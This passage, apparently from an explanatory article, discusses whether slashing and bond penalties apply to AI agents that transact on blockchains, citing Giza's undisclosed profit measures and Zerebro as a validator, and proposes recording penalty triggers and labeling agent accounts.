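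AI agents clearly handle real money already, so a lack of activity does not explain the lack of cases. Giza, whose AI agents manage investments, claims to have carried out a million transactions and to have 10,000 active users. Staking Rewards' *Evaluating Opportunities & Risks of AI Agents in On-Chain Yield Generation* warns that Giza has not disclosed how it measured its agents' profits and that no outsider has verified them. Zerebro, which Alston and colleagues mention as an Ethereum validator, is subject to the same slashing rules as any other validator.

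An agent could also have been slashed without anyone noticing, because a blockchain address doesn't reveal whether a person, a simple script or a language model controls it. Alston and colleagues found that few networks have a public website listing penalties, though anyone who runs the network's software can look them up. They add that a penalty can influence behaviour even if it is rarely applied, much as the threat of dismissal affects employees who never lose their jobs.

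Nobody can yet calculate how often bonds for AI agents would penalize innocent parties. A venue could start to find out by recording every trigger without taking any money, as Solana plans to do for duplicate blocks, and having people investigate a random sample. It would also have to record which accounts belong to AI agents, because current identity standards leave that labeling to whoever registers them.
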